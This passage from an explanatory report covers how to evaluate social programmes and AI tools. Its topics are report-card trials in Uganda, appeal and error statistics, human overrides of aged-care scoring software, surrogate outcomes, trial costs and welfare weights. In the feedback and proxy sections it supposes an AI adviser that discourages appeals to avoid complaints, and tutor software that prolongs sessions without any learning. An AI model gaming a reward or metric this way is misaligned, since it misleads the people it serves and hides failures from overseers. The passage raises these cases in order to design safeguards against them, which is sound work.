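*Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2009) reports a trial in Uganda of giving feedback to the people who used a service as well as to its staff. The trial covered 50 rural dispensaries, where about half the staff were absent on a typical day. Local organisations held meetings at around half of the dispensaries, chosen at random, with villagers, with staff and then with both together. They handed out report cards that compared the dispensary with others and with national standards, and the villagers and staff agreed on a plan.

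J-PAL's *Community-Based Monitoring of Primary Healthcare Providers in Uganda* reports that absence fell by 13 percentage points and that under-five mortality was a third lower in areas with report cards than in comparison areas (97 deaths per 1,000 children, compared with 144). Four years later, it was still 23% lower.

Holding the meetings without the report cards had little effect in a second trial at 25 other dispensaries. Villagers who had seen a card mostly asked for things the staff could change, such as opening hours, while those who had not seen one mostly asked for money and medicines, which neither they nor the staff could supply.

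These results were influential, and a larger trial copied the design. *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2026) reports on this trial, which studied 187 Ugandan health centres and 7,288 households in a programme that began in 2014. After 20 months, the quality of treatment had risen by 0.07 standard deviations and patients' satisfaction by 0.08, and treated centres were less likely to run out of important drugs. But villagers did not monitor staff more or use the centres more, and child deaths did not fall. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an average fall in child deaths of more than about 0.03 standard deviations.

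One explanation for the difference is that fewer young children were dying in Uganda by the time of the later trial. Nationally, 117 of every 1,000 children died before the age of five when the first trial began, compared with 59 when the later one began. Persuading parents to take sick children to a clinic can save lives where many never see a nurse, but once most parents already go, the remaining deaths may be harder to prevent.

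Raffler and colleagues found some support for this by comparing similar programmes in six settings. Clinic use rose only in the three with the highest child mortality. In their own trial, child deaths fell in the areas where the first survey had recorded any. This is suggestive, but the settings differ in many ways besides mortality, and the researchers looked at many subgroups.

The first result may also have been too large. With only 25 dispensaries in each group, one group could have had healthier villages by chance. The result four years later doesn't settle this, because it compares the same villages. In *Power to the people?*, Donato and Garcia Mosqueira (2016) reproduced the original figures from the original data, but the fall in child deaths became smaller and less certain once they allowed for where one of the organisations running the programme had already been working. They also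 found that children in the report-card areas were more likely to be vaccinated before the programme began, which casts doubt on the programme's apparent effect on vaccination.

Low awareness is a less convincing explanation. Fewer than 20% of households in the later trial had heard of the meetings, but attendance at the first trial's meetings was also low, equivalent to about 6% of households in each community.

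Most likely the first trial overstated a real effect, and the effect then shrank as health care improved. A programme that adopts report cards today should expect slightly better treatment from staff but not count on saving lives.

The cards drew on an independent survey in which researchers interviewed households around each centre, including those that did not use it. Their weak point was authority, because villagers could not discipline a nurse or tell whether a shortage of drugs was her fault or the ministry's. The gain in treatment quality was nearly twice as large where local government officials came to the meetings. Those officials have power over staff, but they chose which meetings to attend and may have picked places that were improving anyway.

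### Complaints and appeals

Most programmes wait for people to complain instead of ringing them or surveying their villages, but a programme can fail badly and still receive few complaints. India's subsidized food system, which serves hundreds of millions of people, registered only 8,292 complaints between 2012 and 2016. Muralidharan and colleagues cite an estimate that 32% of the food failed to reach the people it was meant for.

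People have little reason to report a problem if they expect nothing to happen. *Escaping the valley of disengagement* argues that without reports, a government cannot easily improve services where people most need them, so people trust it less and report even less. Those who do complain are probably unusual in that they know they were entitled to something, know where to go, and can spare a day to go there. If software removes a widow from a list and no letter is sent to her, she may not even know there was a decision to dispute.

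Appeals miss errors for the same reasons. Suppose a system refuses 10,000 applicants, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 5% of the wrongly refused appeal and 80% of those win, then:

corrected errors = 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 40

The other 960 errors remain uncorrected. Ten of the people affected appealed and lost, and 950 never appealed. An agency that divided its 40 corrections by 10,000 refusals would report an error rate of 0.4%, when the true rate is 10%.

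The reversal rate, the share of appeals that succeed, is also easy to misread. Suppose 90 people whom the system correctly refused also appeal, and all lose. Then a legal charity starts helping people with a good case, and the share of wrongly refused people who appeal rises from 5% to 20%.

| | Before the charity helps | After |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals by people wrongly refused | 50 | 200 |
| Appeals by people correctly refused | 90 | 90 |
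| Successful appeals | 40 | 160 |
| Reversal rate | 29% | 55% |
| Errors left uncorrected | 960 | 840 |

The reversal rate has nearly doubled, even though the software is as accurate as before and fewer errors remain. A high rate is a good reason to investigate, because it means that many contested decisions are wrong. A low rate is harder to interpret, because the software may be accurate, people with good cases may not be appealing, or the appeal panel may be relying on the same faulty record as the software.

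Checking a random sample avoids most of this. If the agency reviewed 400 of the 10,000 refusals, it would expect to find about 40 errors, as many as the appeals corrected before the charity arrived. It could also estimate that between 7% and 13% of all refusals were wrong. The reviewers would need to gather new evidence, for example by visiting the home, and the sample would still leave out people who never applied.

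Appeals have another weakness when the objective itself is wrong. A panel normally checks whether officials applied the rule correctly. If the father who lost his job appeals, the panel will put the metal roof and three children back into the formula, get $2.62 again and turn him down. The agency will record this as a correct decision. His appeal is still useful if the people who design the formula see his reasons as well as the panel, because a hundred failed appeals that mention a recent job loss are good evidence that the formula should account for it.

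### Staff overrides, auditors and journalists

Staff who meet applicants can sometimes see that a score is wrong before anyone appeals. In Australia, assessors visit older people to decide how much home care they need, using software called the Integrated Assessment Tool. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported on the tool in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the government had administered the system unreasonably. Assessors could not change an automated result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate.

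A Senate committee reached a similar view the next month. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the committee's interim findings blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care and called for an immediate change in the law to let assessors override the tool.

The assessors' own clinical judgement gave them an independent measure, but they had no authority to act on it. One campaigner's petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, describes a partner with a brain tumour who needs physiotherapy to keep walking. The software moved the partner from the third of four levels of support to the third of eight, which the campaigner calls a fraction of the help. The petition also claims that released emails show officials warning the minister, three days before the launch, that assessors would have no power to overrule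 the result. If so, the government already knew about the restriction, and the Ombudsman added a public finding that it was unreasonable.

The petition cites a television investigation that found more than 4,800 people died in 2024–25 while waiting for care. According to the petition, the software began setting people's funding only in November 2025, so it can't have caused those deaths.

The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. That may help some individuals, but routine overrides would also reveal patterns in where assessors disagree with the results. Suppose assessors disagreed with 60 results in every 1,000, and 45 of the 60 concerned people with degenerative illnesses. The designers would know where to look for a missing question. They would not see this pattern if staff had no way to record their disagreement.

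Agencies also have good reasons to limit overrides. An assessor may favour people who are charming or persistent, and supervisors in Udaipur used their discretion to excuse absent nurses. An agency can manage this risk by requiring a written reason for each override and having someone else check a random sample.

Staff also need time and experience to question a result. Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* reports on a British anti-fraud scheme that wrongly stopped payments to 23,000 families because data suggested they had emigrated. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending, found that the tax authority lacked experienced staff and had dropped a check against payroll records. A parent who still draws wages from a British employer has probably not moved abroad, so the payroll check was an independent measure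 of whether a family had emigrated. As far as the newspaper describes it, the scheme was a data check and not an AI system, but one that relied on the same data would need the same safeguard.

Outside auditors can find faults that an agency does not want to look for, if they have the right data. Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the problem with the American hospital software because they had records of patients' illnesses as well as their costs. An auditor who had only compared predicted costs with actual costs would have approved it.

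Journalists rarely have such records, but they can find people who have dropped out of the data, as they did with families whom Samagra Vedika had flagged in Telangana. Like the interviews in Jordan, these cases don't show how common an error is, and the families whom reporters find may be the worst affected. An auditor with access to the files can then draw a random sample and count the errors. Neither journalists nor auditors can usually order a change, and the Australian Ombudsman could only urge one, nearly a year after the software began setting people's funding.

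### When feedback scores become targets

Feedback becomes less reliable once people's careers depend on it. Muralidharan and colleagues warn that officials who are monitored by phone surveys year after year may find counterproductive ways to influence their ratings. For example, an officer in Telangana could look up which farmers had listed phone numbers and serve them first. Officers did not appear to do this in the trial, but the trial covered a single season, and no formal reward or penalty depended on the results.

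Satisfaction scores are especially risky targets. In the later Ugandan trial, patients became more satisfied while children's health did not improve. If the ministry had paid health centres according to satisfaction, staff might have focused more on explaining diagnoses kindly, which has some value, and less on getting them right.

An agency that has to reduce its reversal rate can do so in ways that help people or harm them. It can concede strong cases before they reach the panel, so those families get their money sooner. It can also make the appeal form longer, so fewer people with strong cases finish it.

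The same applies when developers train software on feedback. An AI adviser that is rewarded for avoiding complaints could learn to tell refused applicants that an appeal is hopeless. Complaints would then fall because people had stopped trying. A programme can reduce this risk by visiting a small random sample of applicants each year, including those it refused, and not using the results to set staff pay or train the software.

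## Testing a proxy against welfare and changing the objective

Yearly visits to a sample of families can reveal that a programme is failing, but developers may change their software every few weeks. Between visits, they need a surrogate outcome, which is an early measure that predicts a programme's effect on a later, more important outcome. For example, minutes of maths practice might be a surrogate for exam marks, and a mother's use of a supplement might be a surrogate for her health.

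### When an early measure can stand in for a later one

It isn't enough for the two measures to be correlated. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter criterion for medical trials. Let T record whether a person was in the programme, S the early measure and Y the later outcome. S must help to predict Y, and:

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

Among people with the same S, those in the programme must do no better or worse on Y than those outside it. S then captures the programme's whole effect on Y.

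Suppose ARMMAN wants to use regular listening (S) to predict whether mothers take calcium (Y). In its old records, 40% of regular listeners take calcium, compared with 20% of other mothers. Calls from health workers raise the share who listen regularly from 50% to 60%. If Prentice's criterion holds, the calls raise calcium use by 0.10 × 20, or 2 percentage points. But suppose that talking to a health worker also raises calcium use by 5 points, among listeners and non-listeners alike. The true gain is then 7 points, but the listening figures would predict only 2. SAHELI's behaviour trial could not separate the gain that comes through listening from the gain that comes from the conversation itself.

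An intervention can also improve a proxy while doing harm by a second path. Doctors in the 1980s gave some heart patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were a known sign of higher risk. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo in patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed. Of 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

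The criterion can fail even without a second path. If regular listeners take calcium only because they are careful about their health, the true gain from the calls is zero.

Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine many early measures, which together may capture paths that any one of them misses. They start with older data that include both the early measures and the later outcome, and use them to build a prediction:

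index = expected Y, given S₁, S₂, … and the person's background

They then calculate the index for everyone in a new randomized trial that has only the early measures so far. The difference in the average index between the two groups is their estimate of the effect on the later outcome. They tried this on a job-training programme in California with nine years of employment records. Data from the first year and a half were enough to predict the programme's effect on employment over all nine years.

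ARMMAN could build an index from a mother's listening, whether she knows why she needs calcium, and whether she has any at home. Together, these measures would have to meet Prentice's criterion, and their link to health would have to be the same in the new trial as in the old data. The second condition is hard to meet when software is optimizing the index, because the software may find ways to raise it that nobody was using when researchers collected the old data.

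### A tested proxy under heavy optimization

Suppose each weekly minute of practice with an AI tutor raises a pupil's exam mark by 0.2 points, while each minute of idle chat with it lowers the mark by 0.1 points because it replaces homework. The company can see only total minutes. It runs a randomized trial comparing its original tutor with a version that sends reminders, and finds that 10 extra minutes raise marks by 2 points. It therefore predicts a gain of 0.2 points for every further minute. The table shows gains relative to having no tutor.

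| Version | Practice | Chat | Total minutes | Predicted gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 10 | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| With reminders | 40 | 10 | 50 | 7 | 7 |
| Software times the reminders | 48 | 12 | 60 | 9 | 8.4 |
| Software writes replies to prolong sessions | 40 | 80 | 120 | 21 | 0 |

When software only chooses when to send reminders, the optimization is light and the prediction is only slightly too high. When software writes the replies, pupils spend three times as long with the tutor as they originally did but get no benefit from it.

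The trial was sound. Reminders added only practice, so minutes predicted marks well. A larger trial of the same two versions would have produced the same figure of 0.2 with more precision. The company can now predict a pupil's mark from 120 minutes only if it also knows which version the pupil used, so minutes fail Prentice's criterion.

The practical rule is to measure the final outcome again after each large change. A change is large if it moves the proxy outside the range the trial covered or lets the software do something new, such as write its own replies. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* adds three more triggers: changes in the people served, in what they would use without the tool, and in how they behave once the novelty wears off. In the example, the rule would require new exams at 60 minutes, when little was wrong, and again at 120 minutes,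 when they would reveal the failure. The company should write down its triggers before launch, because once the proxy is rising, people will have a reason to defend it.

### A playbook for testing AI tools in stages

The evaluation playbook from the Center for Global Development, The Agency Fund and IDinsight puts the cheaper checks first. According to *About this playbook*, its opening page, users are unlikely to stay if the model performs badly, and lives are unlikely to improve if users leave. Digital Green has taken FarmerChat, its farming adviser, through the four levels, and Center for Global Development reports these results:

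| Level | What the team checks | FarmerChat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Answers to realistic questions, scored against ideal responses | Further training raised the share of correct responses retrieved in one crop test from 0.26 to over 0.5 |
| Product | Whether people sign up and keep using it | Shorter registration raised completed sign-ups by 21% |
| User | Whether knowledge, trust and behaviour change | About 7 in 10 users surveyed in Kenya said they had acted on its advice |
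| Impact | Whether development outcomes improve relative to a comparison group | Randomized trials under way |

The product's usage figures need careful interpretation. Queries rose by 31% when a phone company stopped charging for the data, which suggests that cost had kept poorer farmers away. Users who opened visual stories had longer sessions, but Digital Green acknowledges that this could reflect confusion. Interviews were more informative than the usage figures about women, who make up 35% of users. The interviews pointed to low trust, and redesigning the product attracted more women than spending more on recruitment did.

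Digital Green used farmers' reports of acting on advice to decide that a randomized trial was worth the money. This is a good use for a proxy because it doesn't treat the reports as proof that harvests improved, which they can't establish.

Organisations using the playbook asked to see how others applied it. In December 2026 the Center responded with case studies, which it introduced in *How Five Organizations Evaluate Their AI Tools*. The Center chose leading organisations, so the cases can serve as models for other teams but are a poor guide to how carefully most AI tools are tested.

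A tool can pass the early levels and still fail because of the clinic or school around it. IDinsight's *Bringing implementation science to AI* describes software that flags patients who need follow-up. If the flags don't reach the health records that staff use, nobody calls the patients back. Checks on the model, the product and its users would not explain why health did not improve, because the tool works and its users like it. Finding the cause requires following a flag through the clinic.

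IDinsight also proposes a different order of work, in which the team runs an impact trial once a product is stable and records possible proxies alongside the final outcome. The team then improves the product through A/B tests, which randomly give users different versions, and compares the versions on the proxies that predicted impact in the trial. When the product has changed enough, the team runs a new trial that includes a group without the tool.

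IDinsight acknowledges that adding the gains from successive A/B tests to the original estimate is risky. Suppose reminders and weekly prizes each raise marks by 2 points when tested alone. If both work by getting the same pupils to practise on Sundays, using them together may raise marks by only 2 points.

### When models change faster than trials finish

The Center for Global Development's *AI RCTs Are Booming* (August 2026) argued that randomized trials must change to be useful for AI. Trials of interventions involving AI were on course to make up a fifth of new registrations in two large registries of economics and development trials, up from a thirtieth less than four years earlier. The average AI trial was planned to last 11.3 months, during which the leading developers would release more than three generations of models.

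Hanney, who co-wrote the note, is more sceptical in *There is no randomising a technological revolution*, expecting hundreds of trials to produce useful but very specific findings about tools that are already out of date.

The comparison group changes during a trial too. Suppose a special tutor raises scores by 0.20 standard deviations and a free chatbot raises them by 0.15, both relative to no AI. If 60% of comparison pupils start using the chatbot by themselves, researchers will measure an effect of:

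0.20 − 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.11

This is the right figure for a ministry deciding whether to buy the tutor, because its pupils would have the chatbot anyway, but it doesn't show whether AI helps pupils learn. Researchers can answer both questions only if they record what the comparison group uses.

The August note proposes a public register of early results and abandoned pilots, so that others don't have to wait for a finished paper. Researchers would also record which models they used and how much those models cost. The note endorses adding a third trial group that gets the version a government could afford to run everywhere, perhaps with a cheaper model or with ordinary officials supervising it. It also calls for trials whose results carry over from one model to the next, but leaves open how to design them. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, recommend standardized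 sets of tasks and evaluation systems that track versions, which would make it easier to repeat a test on a new model.

Some trials produce findings that should still hold after the model they tested is replaced. A school could cheaply repeat the Turkish comparison of hints with answers on each new model. In Sierra Leone, the model changed during the trial, so the researchers tested lessons with a service that was being updated, which is closer than a fixed model to what a ministry would buy.

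Rapid changes in AI models are also a poor reason to rely on proxies instead of trials. If a new model makes an old trial's estimate of learning unreliable, it may also have changed the link the trial found between minutes of use and learning. A company then has no better grounds for trusting its usage figures than for trusting the old estimate.

### Cost and delay

The cost of measuring the final outcome depends mostly on how small an effect the team needs to detect. For a trial that randomizes individual pupils, a standard approximation for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect is:

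pupils in each group = 16 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

| Effect | Pupils in each group | Cost at $10 per pupil tested |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 400 | $8,000 |
| 0.10 | 1,600 | $32,000 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | $128,000 |

The difference between two versions of a tutor is usually smaller than the difference between either version and no tutor, so comparing the versions by exam marks can cost more than the original trial. A team can reasonably use proxies to test small changes and exam marks to test large ones.

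Whether a full trial is worth its cost depends on how much money its result could redirect. Suppose a ministry spends $3 million a year on an AI tutor that has a 20% chance of being useless, and a $200,000 trial would show whether it is. Dropping a useless tutor saves $3 million a year, so the expected saving is $600,000 for each year that the result stays relevant. The trial pays for itself if the result stays relevant for four months. A charity that spends $300,000 a year would need the result to stay relevant for 40 months, so it would do better to share a trial with others who use similar tools.

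Trials may become harder to fund even where they are worth it. AI makes tools cheaper to build, and according to the August note, funders often cap evaluation at a share of the total budget. With a cap of 10%, a $2 million project can spend $200,000 on evaluation, but a project that achieves the same for $500,000 can spend only $50,000. Donors also paid for much of the progress in evaluation over the past two decades, and Center for Global Development's *Donors Weren’t Spending a Lot on Evidence* warned in October 2026 that aid cuts now threaten this work. Anthropic has committed $200 million to large randomized trials, though not all of them will concern AI. This money is not a full substitute for public funding, because an AI developer has an interest in which questions researchers ask about AI.

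Waiting for results also deprives pupils of a tool that works. But few programmes can reach everyone at once. If a ministry can equip only half its schools this year, it can choose them by lottery and compare the two halves without making anyone wait longer.

### Predicting benefit instead of risk

If a trial shows that the proxy is failing, the programme has to change what its software optimizes. One option is to predict how much each recipient would gain from help, instead of their poverty or risk, as Haushofer and colleagues did with cash grants in Kenya.

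This requires a large randomized trial. Suppose a programme wants to know whether help works better for women than for men. Each sex makes up half the sample, so each estimate has twice the variance of an estimate from the whole sample, and subtracting one from the other doubles the variance again. Detecting a difference of 0.10 between the two effects therefore takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of 0.10, or 12,800 instead of 3,200.

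The gain must also be in something that matters. SAHELI already predicts gains, but only in weeks of listening.

### Combining measures with explicit weights

A programme that cares about several outcomes can predict each one and add the weighted predictions together, as in the credit score that counts both profit and well-being. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) analyses this approach. If the predictions are accurate, changing the weights gives the best available combinations of two aims. Each further gain in welfare costs more profit than the one before, so the first gains may cost little. Using data on about 40,000 YouTube videos, the researchers found that recommendations could raise average quality substantially with almost no loss of engagement.

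Welfare is usually harder to predict than profit, and errors matter more as its weight rises. Rolf and colleagues prove that the loss from imperfect predictions is at most:

(1 − α) × average error in profit + α × average error in welfare

Here α is the weight on welfare. If the average errors are 1 for profit and 4 for welfare, the most a lender can lose rises from 1.3 when α is 0.1 to 2.5 when α is 0.5.

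A lender can reduce the damage by moving noisy predictions towards the average, as Meager did with the microcredit trials. Suppose borrowers' true gains in well-being have a standard deviation of 1 point and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 2. True differences then account for 1² ÷ (1² + 2²), or a fifth, of the variance in measured gains, so a borrower who seems to gain 5 points more than average should count as gaining 1 point more.

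### Minimum standards for unrewarded outcomes

Weighting an outcome may not be enough to protect it. The cash programme's software put all 100 hours into recruitment even when each hour of follow-up earned a point. A minimum standard is more direct. If managers require at least 40 hours of follow-up, the software will schedule 60 hours of recruitment, and welfare will be 49 out of a maximum of 50. Any minimum between 30 and 70 hours gives welfare of at least 46, so managers don't need to know the best split.

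The standard must apply to something that staff can measure and can't easily fake. Software will tend to deliver only the minimum. An average can also hide failures. A rule that 90% of families must receive their payments on time would allow a programme to miss the deadline for every family in a remote district that makes up a tenth of its caseload.

### Keeping a randomized comparison group

A programme can keep checking its objective after launch if it continues to assign some help by lottery. Suppose it has 2,000 grants for 10,000 applicants. It gives 1,800 to the highest scorers and draws the other 200 recipients at random from the next 400. A year later, comparing those 200 recipients with the 200 who missed out will show whether grants help people near the cut-off. With groups this size, the comparison would reliably detect only effects of about 0.28 standard deviations or more, so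 the programme would need to pool several years of data to detect smaller ones.

The lottery does little harm if the scores can't really distinguish the 1,801st applicant from the 2,200th. However, it doesn't measure the effect of help on people at the top of the list, and measuring that would mean withholding help from some who seem to need it most. This is hard to justify once there is good evidence that the help works.

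To find out whether the software chooses well, the programme would have to compare it with another way of choosing. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, complain that researchers often treat deployment as the end of their work. They cite studies in which predictions from a single variable did about as well as more complex models. A charity that finds the same result in its own trial can use the simple rule, which will be much easier to maintain after the researchers leave.

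### Limiting how hard the software pushes

The quantilizer, which draws at random from the top-scoring options, limits the damage from a mistake in the scores. Suppose an AI tutor has 1,000 lesson plans that teachers have written, and one of them would do harm in a way that its score doesn't reflect. If the software always uses the highest-scoring plan, it may use the harmful one every time. If it draws at random from the top 100, it uses the harmful plan at most 1% of the time. In general, if the software draws from the top fraction q:

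chance of harm ≤ share of harmful options ÷ q

The guarantee depends on the quality of the original options. If software writes the plans and half of them are harmful, drawing from the top tenth offers no protection.

Caution also reduces the benefit when the proxy is sound. In the earlier example with bell-curve errors, choosing at random from the top tenth of applicants instead of taking the top 1% would cut the average benefit by about a third, from 1.88 standard deviations to 1.24. A programme that distributes a proven vaccine should not accept that loss, but it is probably worth accepting for an AI tutor that has just started writing its own replies.

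### Inferring weights from past decisions

Officials who don't want to state welfare weights could try to infer them from how their programme already chooses recipients. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022) developed a method for this in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*. They estimate how much each household gains from a programme, then work out which weights would make the programme's choice of recipients the best one.

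Suppose the last widow to qualify for a grant would gain $30 from it, and the last married farmer to qualify would gain $45. If the programme is maximizing weighted gains, it must value these two grants equally:

widow's weight × 30 = farmer's weight × 45

So it gives a widow's gain 1.5 times the weight of a farmer's.

Björkegren and colleagues found that Mexico's anti-poverty programme PROGRESA implicitly gave less weight to the welfare of indigenous households than to that of others, even though it gave them priority. Indigenous households benefited more from the programme, by enough that a planner who weighted everyone equally would have favoured them even more strongly.

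Inferring the weights implied by a policy is useful for auditing it, because people can see what the policy implies and object to it. It doesn't establish what officials wanted. They may have cared a great deal about indigenous households and underestimated how much the programme would help those households. The weights also depend on which outcomes the researchers include. A ministry that copies inferred weights into new software will repeat whatever favouritism or neglect shaped the old policy.

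### The choice of weights

Each of these repairs depends on a judgement about whose welfare counts and by how much.

| Repair | What somebody still has to decide |
|---|---|
| Predict benefit | Which benefit to predict, and whether a dollar counts the same for everyone |
| Combine measures | How much of one outcome is worth a unit of another |
| Set minimum standards | Which outcomes and which groups get a minimum, and how high it is |
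| Keep a comparison group | Who may have to wait, and what counts as success |
| Limit optimization | How much expected benefit to give up to avoid a rare harm, and whose harm counts |
| Infer past weights | Which past policy deserves to be copied |

This judgement would remain even if a perfect trial established what two versions of a programme would do for equal numbers of poor and better-off families.

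| Version | Monthly gain for a poor family | Monthly gain for a better-off family |
|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $40 |
| B | $25 | $15 |

Each version is better for one group and worse for the other. Version A produces more money in total. If w is the weight on a poor family's dollar relative to a better-off family's, version B is the better choice when:

25w + 15 > 10w + 40

That is true when w is above about 1.67. More data could make the four dollar figures more precise but could not determine w. Rosenfeld and Xu explain that, in welfare economics, choosing among outcomes like these, where nobody can gain without somebody else losing, is a value judgement.

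A ministry that maximizes total income has set w to 1 and will choose version A. If it publishes w, poor families can argue that their dollars should count double, which would change the choice to version B.
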